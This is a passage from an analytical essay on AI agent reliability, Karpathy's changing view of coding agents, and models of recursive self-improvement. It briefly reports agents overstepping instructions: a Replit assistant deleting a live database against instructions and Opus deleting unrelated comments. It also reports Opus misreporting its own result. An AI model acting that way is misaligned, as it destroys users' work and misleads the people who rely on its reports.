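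A failure rate that falls as a task goes on helps an agent with very long tasks but makes high reliability harder to reach. More of the risk comes at the start, so even short tasks are exposed to it. With κ = 0.6, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability has a horizon of 2.4 hours at 80 percent and only about 50 seconds at 99 percent. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that the two differ by a factor of about 20 at 99 percent. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

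### Can a curve show whether agents recover?

The falling failure rate that Hamilton and Ord inferred from the curve may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a low, constant failure rate per minute on easy tasks and a higher, constant one on hard tasks. It completes many short tasks of both kinds, but almost all the long tasks it completes are easy ones. In the pooled results, the failure rate appears to fall with time, even though it stays constant within each task.

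In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves like METR's can't rule this out, and proposes running the same task twice. Under a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. If the agent became less likely to fail as it went on, succeeding twice at the shorter task would be harder.

In METR's data on repeated runs, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in the older data, the evidence suggested a rising rate, as if errors compounded. In the newer data, the base analysis also suggested a rising rate for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed from people's attempts. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't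 verify. I would not rely much on evidence for either a rising or a falling rate yet.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also claims that failure accelerates. It projects 42 percent success over 8 steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2 percent, so the projection cannot come from compounding that average.

### How many months a nine takes

On Ord's original model, each further nine shortens the reliable horizon about tenfold. To get back to the same task length, the agent's horizon must grow tenfold, which takes log₂10, or 3.32, doublings. If d is the time in which horizons double, the time per nine is

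$$T_{\text{nine}} = 3.32\,d.$$

In its original paper, METR found that horizons doubled about every 7 months, so each nine would take about 23 months. More recent estimates put the doubling time at around 4 months, or about 13 months per nine. At Tesla, Karpathy saw two or three nines in five years, or 20 to 30 months each. Agents on METR's older trend were therefore gaining nines about as fast as Tesla's cars did, and on the recent trend they are gaining them roughly twice as fast.

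The rule is therefore compatible with fast progress, since it doesn't specify how long each nine takes. If every nine takes the same time, the error rate falls exponentially, which people who expect rapid progress also believe.

Take a 16-hour task that an agent now completes half the time. On the constant-rate model, it would reach higher standards after these periods:

| Success rate | Doublings needed | If horizons double every 4 months | If they double every 7 months |
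|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |
| 99.99% | 12.8 | 4.3 years | 7.4 years |
| 99.999% | 16.1 | 5.4 years | 9.4 years |

This table gives Karpathy's decade only if you assume the slower trend and require five nines on a two-day task. If you assume the faster trend and accept 99 percent, it gives two years. Both estimates are compatible with the march of nines.

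The newest figures fit the faster trend. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, each additional nine of reliability takes 12 months.

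The table may be too optimistic for several reasons. With Hamilton's κ of 0.6, each nine takes 5.5 doublings instead of 3.3, or 22 months on the 4-month trend. Some doublings may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 14-minute horizon for 99 percent reliability is within the 2-to-30-minute range, where task length is a poor predictor of whether an agent will fail.

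The calculation also measures time in months, while Karpathy's rule is about how much work each nine takes. AI companies have been putting more money and computing power into each generation of models. If each nine still takes the same number of months, it takes more work than the last, and progress would slow if spending stopped rising.

Reliability may also be improving faster on some tasks than on others. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, uses METR's own caveats to point out that its tasks can be scored by a program and that very few penalize mistakes. A test that lets an agent make a mistake and try again is a weak guide to the jobs where extra nines of reliability matter most. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on OpenAI's real research work, the 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend suggests.

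METR's November update contains a similar warning. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is hard to say what a 99 percent success rate would mean on work like this, let alone how soon agents will reach it.

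### Reliability apart from capability

A success rate combines how much an agent can do with whether it behaves the same way each time, and an employer would want to know these separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently agents behave. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, and they used only the 26 of its tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors.

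Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, renamed and rearranged the data the agent received, and made tools fail 20 percent of the time. After each task, they also asked the agent how confident it was.

The score for consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of the five attempts at a task that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. By design, the score does not measure ability, so an agent that fails consistently still scores well.

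Two years of new models brought only small gains in overall reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The details are more useful than the total:

- Agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when somebody merely phrased the request differently.
- Small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so, perhaps because a large model knows more ways to attempt a task.
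- The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service desk much less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.
- Stated confidence came to match the average success rate better. On GAIA, however, agents got no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong.

The study shows that laboratories can raise average scores without making the remaining failures easier to predict. Some people also cite it as proof that the nines are not coming, which goes too far because Karpathy's nines refer to success rates, and those rose over the same two years. An agent that improves from 20 to 50 percent on every task becomes far more capable but less consistent by the study's measure. The study also used one software setup per test and only 26 customer-service tasks.

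In METR's data, though, a 50 percent success rate often doesn't mean an even chance on every task. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when an agent attempted a METR task several times, all attempts had the same result in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. Some of those cases are weak evidence of consistency, because the tasks were far too easy or too hard for the model. But the agent can do some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and a firm that knew which were which could assign only the first kind.

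### How many nines a job needs

Patel objected to the comparison with cars. He said self-driving teams spent much of their time on perception and common sense, which language models now supply from the start. He also said another copy of a model costs little, while another robotaxi requires a new car. Karpathy agreed about the cost, and said that "bits are a million times easier" than the physical world. He was less sure how much language models already supply, because they are still fallible and have gaps that somebody must fill.

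The strongest objection is that most mistakes in desk work do little harm. A bad sentence injures nobody, and a programmer can undo a bad change to a file. Karpathy accepts this for vibe coding, where people build small things for themselves. He thinks software that other people depend on should meet a standard close to that for cars, since one mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He considers programming harder than driving in one respect, because it covers many more kinds of situations.

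Rabanser and colleagues mention a case of the kind Karpathy has in mind, in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are typically harmless and a few are catastrophic. The harm done by an average mistake is therefore a poor guide to the risk. A firm can limit the damage without waiting for another nine of reliability, by keeping a backup or refusing an agent permission to delete anything, but there are fewer such safeguards for a car at speed.

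Checking an agent's work can also add nines to its reliability. In the earlier 100-step task, where each step is 99 percent reliable, suppose automatic tests catch nine errors in ten and the agent fixes them. Each step then becomes 99.9 percent reliable, and the chance of finishing rises from 37 to 90 percent. METR's repeated runs suggest that agents tend to fail again at the tasks they failed before, so retrying helps less than it would if failures were independent. With independent failures, a second attempt would raise a 90 percent success rate to 99 percent.

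Where no program can judge the result, a person has to check it. Suppose a job takes someone an hour, and checking an agent's version takes six minutes. If the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and the person redoes the failures, the job takes the person an average of 6 + 6 = 12 minutes, which saves 80 percent of the hour. A second nine, or 99 percent reliability, reduces the average to 6.6 minutes and raises the saving to 89 percent. The first nine brings most of the benefit, and checking accounts for 6 of the 6.6 minutes that remain after the second. A firm can drop the check only when the agent is reliable enough to work alone, and that may take several more nines.

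Coding assistants could spread widely while they were still unreliable because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. They add that an agent which fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement. Karpathy expects office work to have its own equivalents of the remote workers who help stuck self-driving cars, so a job may look automated while somebody is still watching it. He also expects equivalents of the legal and insurance questions about self-driving cars, and of the people who put traffic cones on Waymo's cars to stop them.

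But Karpathy's own standard for an agent was a human employee, and employees aren't 99.999 percent reliable. In METR's sample, skilled people failed about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, though the setting was artificial. Firms employ fallible people because they usually notice when they are stuck and ask for help. An agent that did this could be employable at a success rate well below 99 percent, so the lack of progress on GAIA in recognising wrong answers may matter more to Karpathy's ten-year timeline than the next nine of reliability.

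## Unreliable code, and how Karpathy changed his mind

Karpathy's most detailed evidence against the agents of 2025 came from nanochat, the teaching program he had just released when he spoke to Patel. He gave up on coding agents while writing it. By the end of the year, agents were writing most of his code.

nanochat does everything from training a small chatbot to putting it on a web page. Willison describes it as mostly Python with a little Rust. For about $24 an hour, anyone can rent the eight graphics processors (GPUs) it runs on, and four hours of training produce a model of 561 million weights that can hold a simple conversation. Karpathy wanted students to read the code and change it, so he kept it short and plain.

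The work took him a little over a month. When someone on X asked how much of the code he had written by hand, he said basically all of it, apart from autocomplete. In the same reply, quoted in a Hacker News thread, he said he had tried Claude and Codex agents "a few times" and found them "net unhelpful". He suggested nanochat might be too unlike the code the models were trained on.

### Where the agents went wrong

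The example he gave Patel was about gradients. nanochat trains on eight GPUs at once, each with its own copy of the network and its own share of the data. From its share, each GPU calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which every weight should change to reduce the error. The eight copies have to stay identical, so the GPUs average their gradients before any weight changes:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} g_i.$$

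PyTorch, the library that nanochat uses, has a standard component for this called Distributed Data Parallel, or DDP. A programmer wraps the network in DDP, which then averages the gradients automatically while the GPUs are still calculating them. Karpathy had instead written his own averaging routine inside the optimiser, the part of the program that changes the weights. The agents kept trying to add DDP.

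Using both would have averaged the gradients twice. Averaging eight identical numbers gives the same number, so nanochat would probably have trained just as well, but with more traffic between the GPUs and one more component for a student to understand. A test of the finished chatbot would not have caught the mistake.

The agents also added error-handling code that Karpathy didn't want. A company's website needs such code so that one bad request doesn't bring down the whole site. A teaching program can stop when something goes wrong, and the extra lines make it harder to read. In several places the agents called functions that the libraries' developers had already replaced. Karpathy could clean all this up, but the work cancelled out whatever the agents had saved him.

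The agents could have read the whole program, since its roughly 83,000 tokens fitted into the context windows of the leading models at the time. Karpathy sometimes pasted all of it into GPT-5 Pro, the strongest model he used, when he could wait 20 minutes for an answer, and the answers were often surprisingly good. He blamed the agents' failures on what they had memorised, the same complaint that motivates his idea of a "cognitive core".

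### What he called slop, and what he found useful

Karpathy's "slop" remark, which people often quote as a verdict on AI agents in general, came at the end of this discussion of code. He was objecting to the code that models wrote for a project like his, and to companies that oversold it. He had just said that models know a technique from published papers but can't fit it into a program with its own style and assumptions. The models were "not there", he went on, and the industry was pretending "like this is amazing, and it's not. It's slop." Moments later he said that the models were amazing and still needed a lot of work.

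He did use AI for nanochat, and his favourite tool was autocomplete. He went to the place where the code belonged and typed the first few letters, and the model usually supplied the rest. This specified what he wanted, and where, in a few keystrokes, while describing it to an agent in English took more typing.

He also let a model write some of the code that produces nanochat's report at the end of a run. This was routine work, and a mistake would do little harm. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was a harder job. Karpathy had a Python version that he understood completely, and he wanted a faster one in Rust, a language he was fairly new to. He let a model write some of the Rust because there is a lot of Rust code for models to learn from and he had tests to check the new version.

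### New code or unusual code

Karpathy concluded from all this that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before", and this conclusion helped to lengthen his timelines.

The DDP example supports a narrower conclusion, that the agents had trouble departing from a convention. It doesn't show that they were unable to write something new. Averaging gradients across GPUs is a standard technique, and nanochat was unusual because it left out the standard component for it. A researcher who tests a small change inside ordinary training code would run into this problem much less often.

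It was also weak evidence for a forecast about a whole field. One programmer with unusually firm ideas about style had tried agents a few times on one program. He knew the code so well that he could write it quickly himself, so an agent could save him less time than it could save a beginner. The same agents might have been worth using for someone else then.

### November and December

Karpathy changed his mind almost at once. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* summarises a long account of his work that he posted on X on 26 January 2026. By his own rough estimates, in November he wrote about 80 percent of his code himself, with autocomplete, and left 20 percent to agents; in December agents wrote 80 percent and he did the remaining 20 percent as edits and touch-ups. He called it the biggest change to how he works in about two decades of programming,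 and said that Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

According to The Decoder's headline, Karpathy had called agents "useless" three months earlier. When he said they "just don't work," he was talking about using them to replace an employee. But he had also found them not worth using for serious programming, and he did reverse that judgment.

Karpathy gave more detail about December in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*. (He had a language model clean up the transcript of this talk, and checked the result himself.) He was on a break, with more time than usual, and noticed that the pieces of code he asked for came out fine. He asked for larger ones, and those came out fine too. Soon he couldn't remember when he had last corrected anything, and he ended up with a folder full of side projects.

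Several things changed in the same few weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models, and The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* names Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 as the ones that changed his mind. He also had more time to learn how to use agents, and he had moved from a teaching program in which every line mattered to side projects in which few did. In October, he had already thought agents were suited to that sort of work. We therefore can't tell from his testimony how much of the improvement came from the models.

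### Back to nanochat in February

A fairer comparison would test newer models on the same program. In early February 2026, Yuchen Jin of the University of Washington asked two of them, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, to speed up nanochat's training run overnight. gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026), a post on a blog with an AI narrator, quotes the exchange that followed. Opus 4.6 shortened the run by 1.7 percent, from 174.42 to 171.40 minutes. Codex 5.3 produced some interesting ideas, but the model it trained was slightly worse.

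Karpathy replied that he had tried the same thing "and basically failed". Some compiler settings, for example, make training 1 percent faster but add 30 minutes of preparation. On a three-hour run, the faster training saves less than two minutes, and he wouldn't rely on a model to notice that the run takes longer overall. Another easy gain was to delete a step that converts numbers to higher precision, but Karpathy had put it there on purpose, and only a controlled experiment could show whether the program could do without it.

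Opus also had trouble with simpler things. It deleted comments that had nothing to do with its task, and ignored Karpathy's written style rules, though it could list every violation when he asked. In one case its table of results showed that a setting of 20 was best, but it reported 12. Karpathy still found the models "incredibly net useful" for well-defined tasks under supervision. He had twice tried letting them run experiments by themselves, and had ideas for a third attempt.

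Later in February he set a team of eight agents to do research on nanochat, and that failed too, according to another gu-log post. He succeeded with autoresearch, a system he released in early March. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its agents ran 700 experiments in two days and found improvements to nanochat's training that Karpathy had missed. He had given the agents one number to improve and told them what they were allowed to change. This success came so soon after the February failures that better instructions probably explain much of it.

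### "Basically work since"

Karpathy's best-known statement of the change came at the end of February, when he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". Willison, who quotes the post, also says coding agents became really good at the end of 2025, though he puts it in November.

The example in the post was a dashboard for the cameras at Karpathy's home. According to NewsX, an agent logged into a server and set up secure access, downloaded and tested a model for analysing video, built a web page to display the results, and wrote a report. When it ran into errors, it looked up solutions and fixed them. The job took about 30 minutes, and Karpathy did nothing in the meantime. He said it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He added that agents still needed a person for direction, judgement, taste and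 oversight.

About a week later he wrote on X, "this is what post-agi feels like", because he hadn't touched anything. The post was playful, not an announcement that AGI had arrived, and about two weeks later he described the same tools as partly like a child.

That description comes from an interview on the podcast No Priors, released on 20 March. He said he had probably not typed a line of code since December and spent 16 hours a day giving instructions to agents. When they failed, he usually blamed himself for not giving them good enough instructions or a good enough memory tool. But he also said that working with an agent was like talking to a brilliant PhD student who has programmed all their life and, at the same time, to a 10-year-old. If you push the tools too far, he said, the whole thing becomes "net not useful". He had used nearly the same words about nanochat in October, but by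 March he could hand over far more work before he reached that point.

### The faults that remained

In January Karpathy had said that the models' mistakes had changed from simple syntax errors to "subtle conceptual errors that a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do". Models made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. They didn't ask when something was unclear or point out contradictions, and they rarely objected to a bad idea. They could write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then shorten the code as soon as he asked. He advised people to watch agents "like a hawk" if the code mattered, and predicted a "slopacolypse" in 2026, a flood of material that is almost right.

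Karpathy made the same complaint about bloated code in October, January and April. At Sequoia's conference for founders, which Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* dates to 20 April, he said that reading the agents' code sometimes gave him a heart attack: "It works, but it is gross." So when he went from calling agents "not net useful" to calling them a huge net improvement, he had changed his mind about whether their benefits outweighed their faults, many of which remained.

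Some mistakes were more serious than ugly code. Karpathy's project MenuGen makes pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. Customers sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment company Stripe. His agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so the many people who use different addresses for the two would pay and receive nothing. The code would pass any test in which the addresses were the same. Karpathy's solution was to give each user a permanent ID, which takes little skill to program but requires someone to think about how customers behave.

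In early 2026 Karpathy reduced the training of a language model to about 200 lines of Python, in a project called microGPT. He repeatedly asked models to simplify the code that far, and none could, though they understood his version perfectly well once he had written it. This is better evidence than the DDP example for his claim about code that has never been written, because the models had to find something new and didn't. But the task is very specific, and few researchers need the shortest possible program.

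Karpathy's explanation for this mixture of strengths and weaknesses is that companies train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. A language model wrote the summary of his April talk, which he read before posting, and reduced the idea to a rough formula:

$$\text{capability} \approx \text{verifiability} \times \text{training attention} \times \text{data coverage} \times \text{economic value}$$

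The factors are multiplied because one missing factor is enough to hold a model back, though nobody can put numbers on them. Coding is high on all four. But as far as Karpathy can tell, models get no reward for elegant code, so their code doesn't become more elegant. He thinks this could change, because nothing fundamental prevents the labs from rewarding elegance and they just haven't done it yet. Brevity, at least, should be easy to reward, since a program can count lines and check that the shorter version gives the same results.

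### June, from inside Anthropic

Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026. On 9 June, in a post about the company's new model, Claude Fable 5, he wrote that working software now comes "out on a tap" and that his own demand for it was growing. He also wrote that month that Claude "basically joins the team", though the previous October he had said that you wouldn't hire such a system even as an intern.

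He was now writing about his employer's product. He had explained the problem with this on No Priors in March, when he was still independent. He said that people inside a laboratory can't say some things, that the organisation wants them to say others, and that they feel the pressure even if nobody forces them. His posts from January to April therefore carry more weight, and they are also more specific about what goes wrong.

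### What controlled studies found

Programmers can be badly mistaken about how much AI helps them. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 tasks, typically about two hours long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

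The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI. The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent.

Like Karpathy with nanochat, these developers knew their code well and had high standards for it. The trial therefore supports his October verdict, at least for experts working on their own projects. It can't test what he said about December, since the developers used models from before the interview.

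METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the first group and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the second.

A more basic problem with the trial was that some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so the true saving is probably larger than the measured one. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considered its data weak evidence for how much, and decided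 to change the trial's design.

The refusals fit Karpathy's remark that he can hardly imagine going back to writing code by hand. But the first trial showed that developers can like a tool and believe in it while it slows them down, so their reluctance to give it up doesn't measure its value.

### More code, and what became of it

Karpathy said in January that the main effect on him was that he did more, and that speed was secondary. He took on projects that would not have been worth the effort before, and some he would not have known how to do. A trial that times people on fixed tasks does not measure this, because it includes only work they would have done anyway.

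One way around the problem is to count what developers produce, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang did in a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 under the title *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

If both figures applied to the same developers, they would be doing 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much coding per release. Bloated code could explain part of this, and so could the time people need to review and test what agents write, which grows with the amount of code. Some of the extra coding may also be useful without leading to a release, like Karpathy's camera dashboard, which he had no reason to release. Still, the study is a good reason not to measure progress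 by the amount of code. Knowing that agents write 80 percent of the code is not enough to tell how much more gets done.

Agents have produced clear gains where a program can check the result. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, a program he first wrote about 20 years earlier to fill web pages with a shop's data. His agent tried around 120 changes. The resulting version was 53 percent faster on the benchmark and made 61 percent fewer requests for memory, even though hundreds of people had already worked on Liquid. Willison gives much of the credit to its 974 automatic tests, which let the agent see at once when a change had broken something.

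The port of Bun in July 2026 was a similar but much larger success, with people supervising the agents. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Anyone who ports a program already has a working version to compare the new one with. Karpathy's Rust tokenizer had this advantage too, and he trusted a model with it even in October 2025. The ports that models handle have grown enormously since then. Neither Liquid nor Bun required an agent to decide what the software should do, which is where the MenuGen agent went wrong.

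### What the reversal refutes

Karpathy's October verdict may well have been correct when he gave it. METR's first trial supports it, and he still thinks that agents didn't work before December. But he also gave the impression that they would stay that way for a long time, and that proved wrong. Although he made no separate forecast for coding agents, he expected the problems with agents in general to take about a decade to fix. Nothing he told Patel suggested that the tools he found unhelpful would be writing most of his code within two months.

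This should lower our confidence in the ten-year estimate, which rested on his general sense of how long such problems take. Programming is the field he knows best, and he had used the tools that month. If he misjudged the pace of progress there, it is hard to see why he would judge it better for office work, where he has less experience.

However, programming was the field most likely to produce a surprise, because code is text that tests can check, and because companies pay well for it, so the laboratories concentrate on it. Karpathy made this point in April 2026, when he contrasted OpenAI's best coding model, which could restructure a whole code base in an hour, with the company's free voice assistant, which still got simple questions wrong. Rapid progress in programming is therefore weak evidence about progress in other fields.

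His own use of agents outside programming shows the difference. In January 2026 he built one called Dobby that controls the lights, heating and security cameras in his house. But he said on No Priors that he had not given it access to his email or calendar, mainly because of security and privacy. A new office assistant would usually get both on the first day. In a post on 26 March, Karpathy (2026) looked forward to telling an agent to build MenuGen and having it do everything, including the accounts, payments and web address. He described this as "just barely technically possible".

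He also still thought the memory problem was open. On No Priors he said researchers had yet to properly develop the science of changing a model's weights after training without damaging its other abilities. In April he told the founders at Sequoia's event that agents were "like interns" and that a person had to remain in charge of judgement, taste and oversight. An employer might well accept this in an intern's first month. After a year, though, the intern would have learned how the firm works, while Karpathy's agents would still depend on what he wrote down for them.

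Karpathy does not seem to have withdrawn the ten-year figure. He did not mention it on No Priors or at Sequoia's event, and he is not known to have repeated or abandoned it publicly since. He may still believe it, since agents that can stand in for any employee had not arrived by the summer of 2026, but he may equally no longer find the question useful. People who cite his reversal as proof that he now expects AGI soon are claiming more than he has said.

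The claim about growth also stands, because it never depended on whether coding agents worked in 2025. But the reversal weakens one of his reasons for disagreeing with people who expect an explosion. He had accepted Patel's point that models were worst at the kind of code AI research needs. By March 2026 he was letting agents run experiments on nanochat overnight, and he said on No Priors that researchers at the leading laboratories were actively automating themselves away. If he still expects two percent growth, he can no longer cite the weakness of coding agents as a reason.

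## Whether AI that improves AI is business as usual

Karpathy has another reason to expect no break in the trend, which would apply even if coding agents were strong. Programmers have used software to build better software since the first compilers, so he regards AI that helps to build AI as one more step in an old process. The process is old, but whether it could now speed up depends on how strong the feedback is, which people began trying to measure in 2026.

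### Tools that build tools

The argument came up when Patel pointed out that programmers had gained many useful tools, such as compilers and better languages, without setting off an intelligence explosion. He put autocomplete in the same category, but thought a system that replaced the programmer would belong in a different one. Karpathy answered that he found it hard to say where AI begins.

Early programmers wrote assembly code, which spells out each instruction for the processor. Compilers then let them write in languages such as C and produced the assembly code for them. Later tools coloured the code to make it easier to read and caught basic mistakes before the program ran. Search engines helped programmers who got stuck, and Karpathy counts them as AI because ranking pages is an AI problem. Autocomplete and agents followed. Each tool helped engineers build the next, and each time they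 handed over some routine work and moved to more abstract work.

Karpathy uses the term "autonomy slider" to describe how the automated share of a job rises gradually while people supervise the rest. In a call centre, for example, he expects AI to do 80 percent of the work and pass the other 20 percent to people, who would each supervise a few AIs.

Patel later asked whether a true AGI, working like a million copies of Karpathy in parallel, would cause an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said yes, "but it's business as usual", because the explosion had been going on for decades. Patel objected that automation covers things people can already do. Karpathy replied that people also invent things, and that he would count inventing as part of the automation.

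This reply makes the comparison with compilers harder to defend. People designed every earlier tool on his list, using the tools they already had. If inventing is on the slider too, the automated share of work eventually includes designing the next tool.

Part of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some people use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers nearly everything humans have ever built. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Karpathy is right under the broad definition, but hardly anyone disputes his claim in that sense. To avoid this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as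 researchers or chips. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", which compilers never came close to achieving.

### Chollet's version of the argument

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a similar argument eight years earlier, in an essay dated 27 November 2017. The essay is titled *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* on his site, though critics at the time gave the title as "The Impossibility". He thought that people who expected an explosion misunderstood both intelligence and how self-improving systems behave.

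François Chollet's example of a self-improving system is science, whose results produce better instruments and methods, which lead to more results. In an interview transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepts that self-improvement is real but says that it typically doesn't end in an explosion, because no system exists in isolation. When you speed up one part, another becomes the bottleneck. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he goes further and argues that scientific progress is linear, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially and each generation builds on the results of the last.

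Karpathy says the intelligence explosion is already under way, while Chollet, describing the same history, says there won't be one. Both expect AI research to continue much as science and computing have so far.

Nine days after the essay appeared, MIRI, a research institute that had long warned about superhuman AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was annoyed that Chollet relied on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats brute-force search on random problems. Real problems aren't random, so the theorem has little bearing on what AI can do. Aaronson also rejected Chollet's claim that extremely intelligent people don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. But he thought the essay contained some valuable criticism, and the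 argument from science doesn't depend on the theorem or the claim about geniuses.

The argument from science has a different weakness, because whether progress is "linear" depends on the unit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of chess players. Elo is logarithmic, and each 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Science has no agreed unit, so we can't conclude much from the shape of its curve.

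### How strong the feedback is

Ord starts from a model that economists often use. A is the capability of an AI system, k is a constant, and r is the strength of the feedback:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}.$$

For any r above zero, a more capable system improves faster, so there is self-improvement. What matters for an explosion is the growth rate in percent, which is kA^(r−1). It falls as A rises if r is below 1 and stays constant if r is exactly 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If r is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date:

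$$t^{*} = \frac{A_0^{\,1-r}}{(r-1)\,k}.$$

Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Something the model leaves out has to intervene before that date, but A may have grown enormously by then.

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 percent a year:

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
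| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |

With r = 1.5, A becomes infinite in year 20. But after five years the three cases are still so close that a modest measurement error could hide the difference. Karpathy told Patel that the speed-up from tools was "just so smooth". Growth is smooth in all three columns, so we can't infer from smoothness which one we are in.

Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Bloom and other economists on older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where the estimated strength of the feedback was well below 1 for a fixed number of researchers. Steady progress required more and more research effort. Computing therefore needed both better tools and a growing number of researchers, funded by firms and governments, to stay on its exponential path.

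This is where replacing the researcher could make a difference. Ord uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As long as the researchers are human, better software doesn't create more of them, so the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1. This case covers both the tools in Karpathy's history and the scientists in Chollet's.

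Now suppose that AI does the research. The amount of research labour is then L = CA, where C is the available computing power and A is how efficiently the software uses it. Putting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

Ideas are as hard to find as before, but an improvement in the software now adds researchers, so the exponent has risen by λ. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the exponent goes from 0.5 to 1.2. Full automation therefore makes a runaway possible but doesn't guarantee it. With the same λ and β = 0.9, the exponent would reach only 0.8, and growth would still slow down.

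Ord also gives a reason to doubt the most extreme outcome. A laboratory has to design, train and test a model before the model can help with its successor, and he calls the length of this cycle the generation time. In a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next one. If the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into four years. But if no cycle can take less than three months, the first four doublings take 3.75 years and speed then doubles every three months, which is very fast but never infinite. Ord proves that A can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and he thinks it highly unlikely that it can.

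### The work that remains

A simple calculation shows why decades of better tools never set off a runaway. Let f be the share of research work that AI can do instantly. If everything else takes as long as before, the speed-up is at most

$$S = \frac{1}{1-f}.$$

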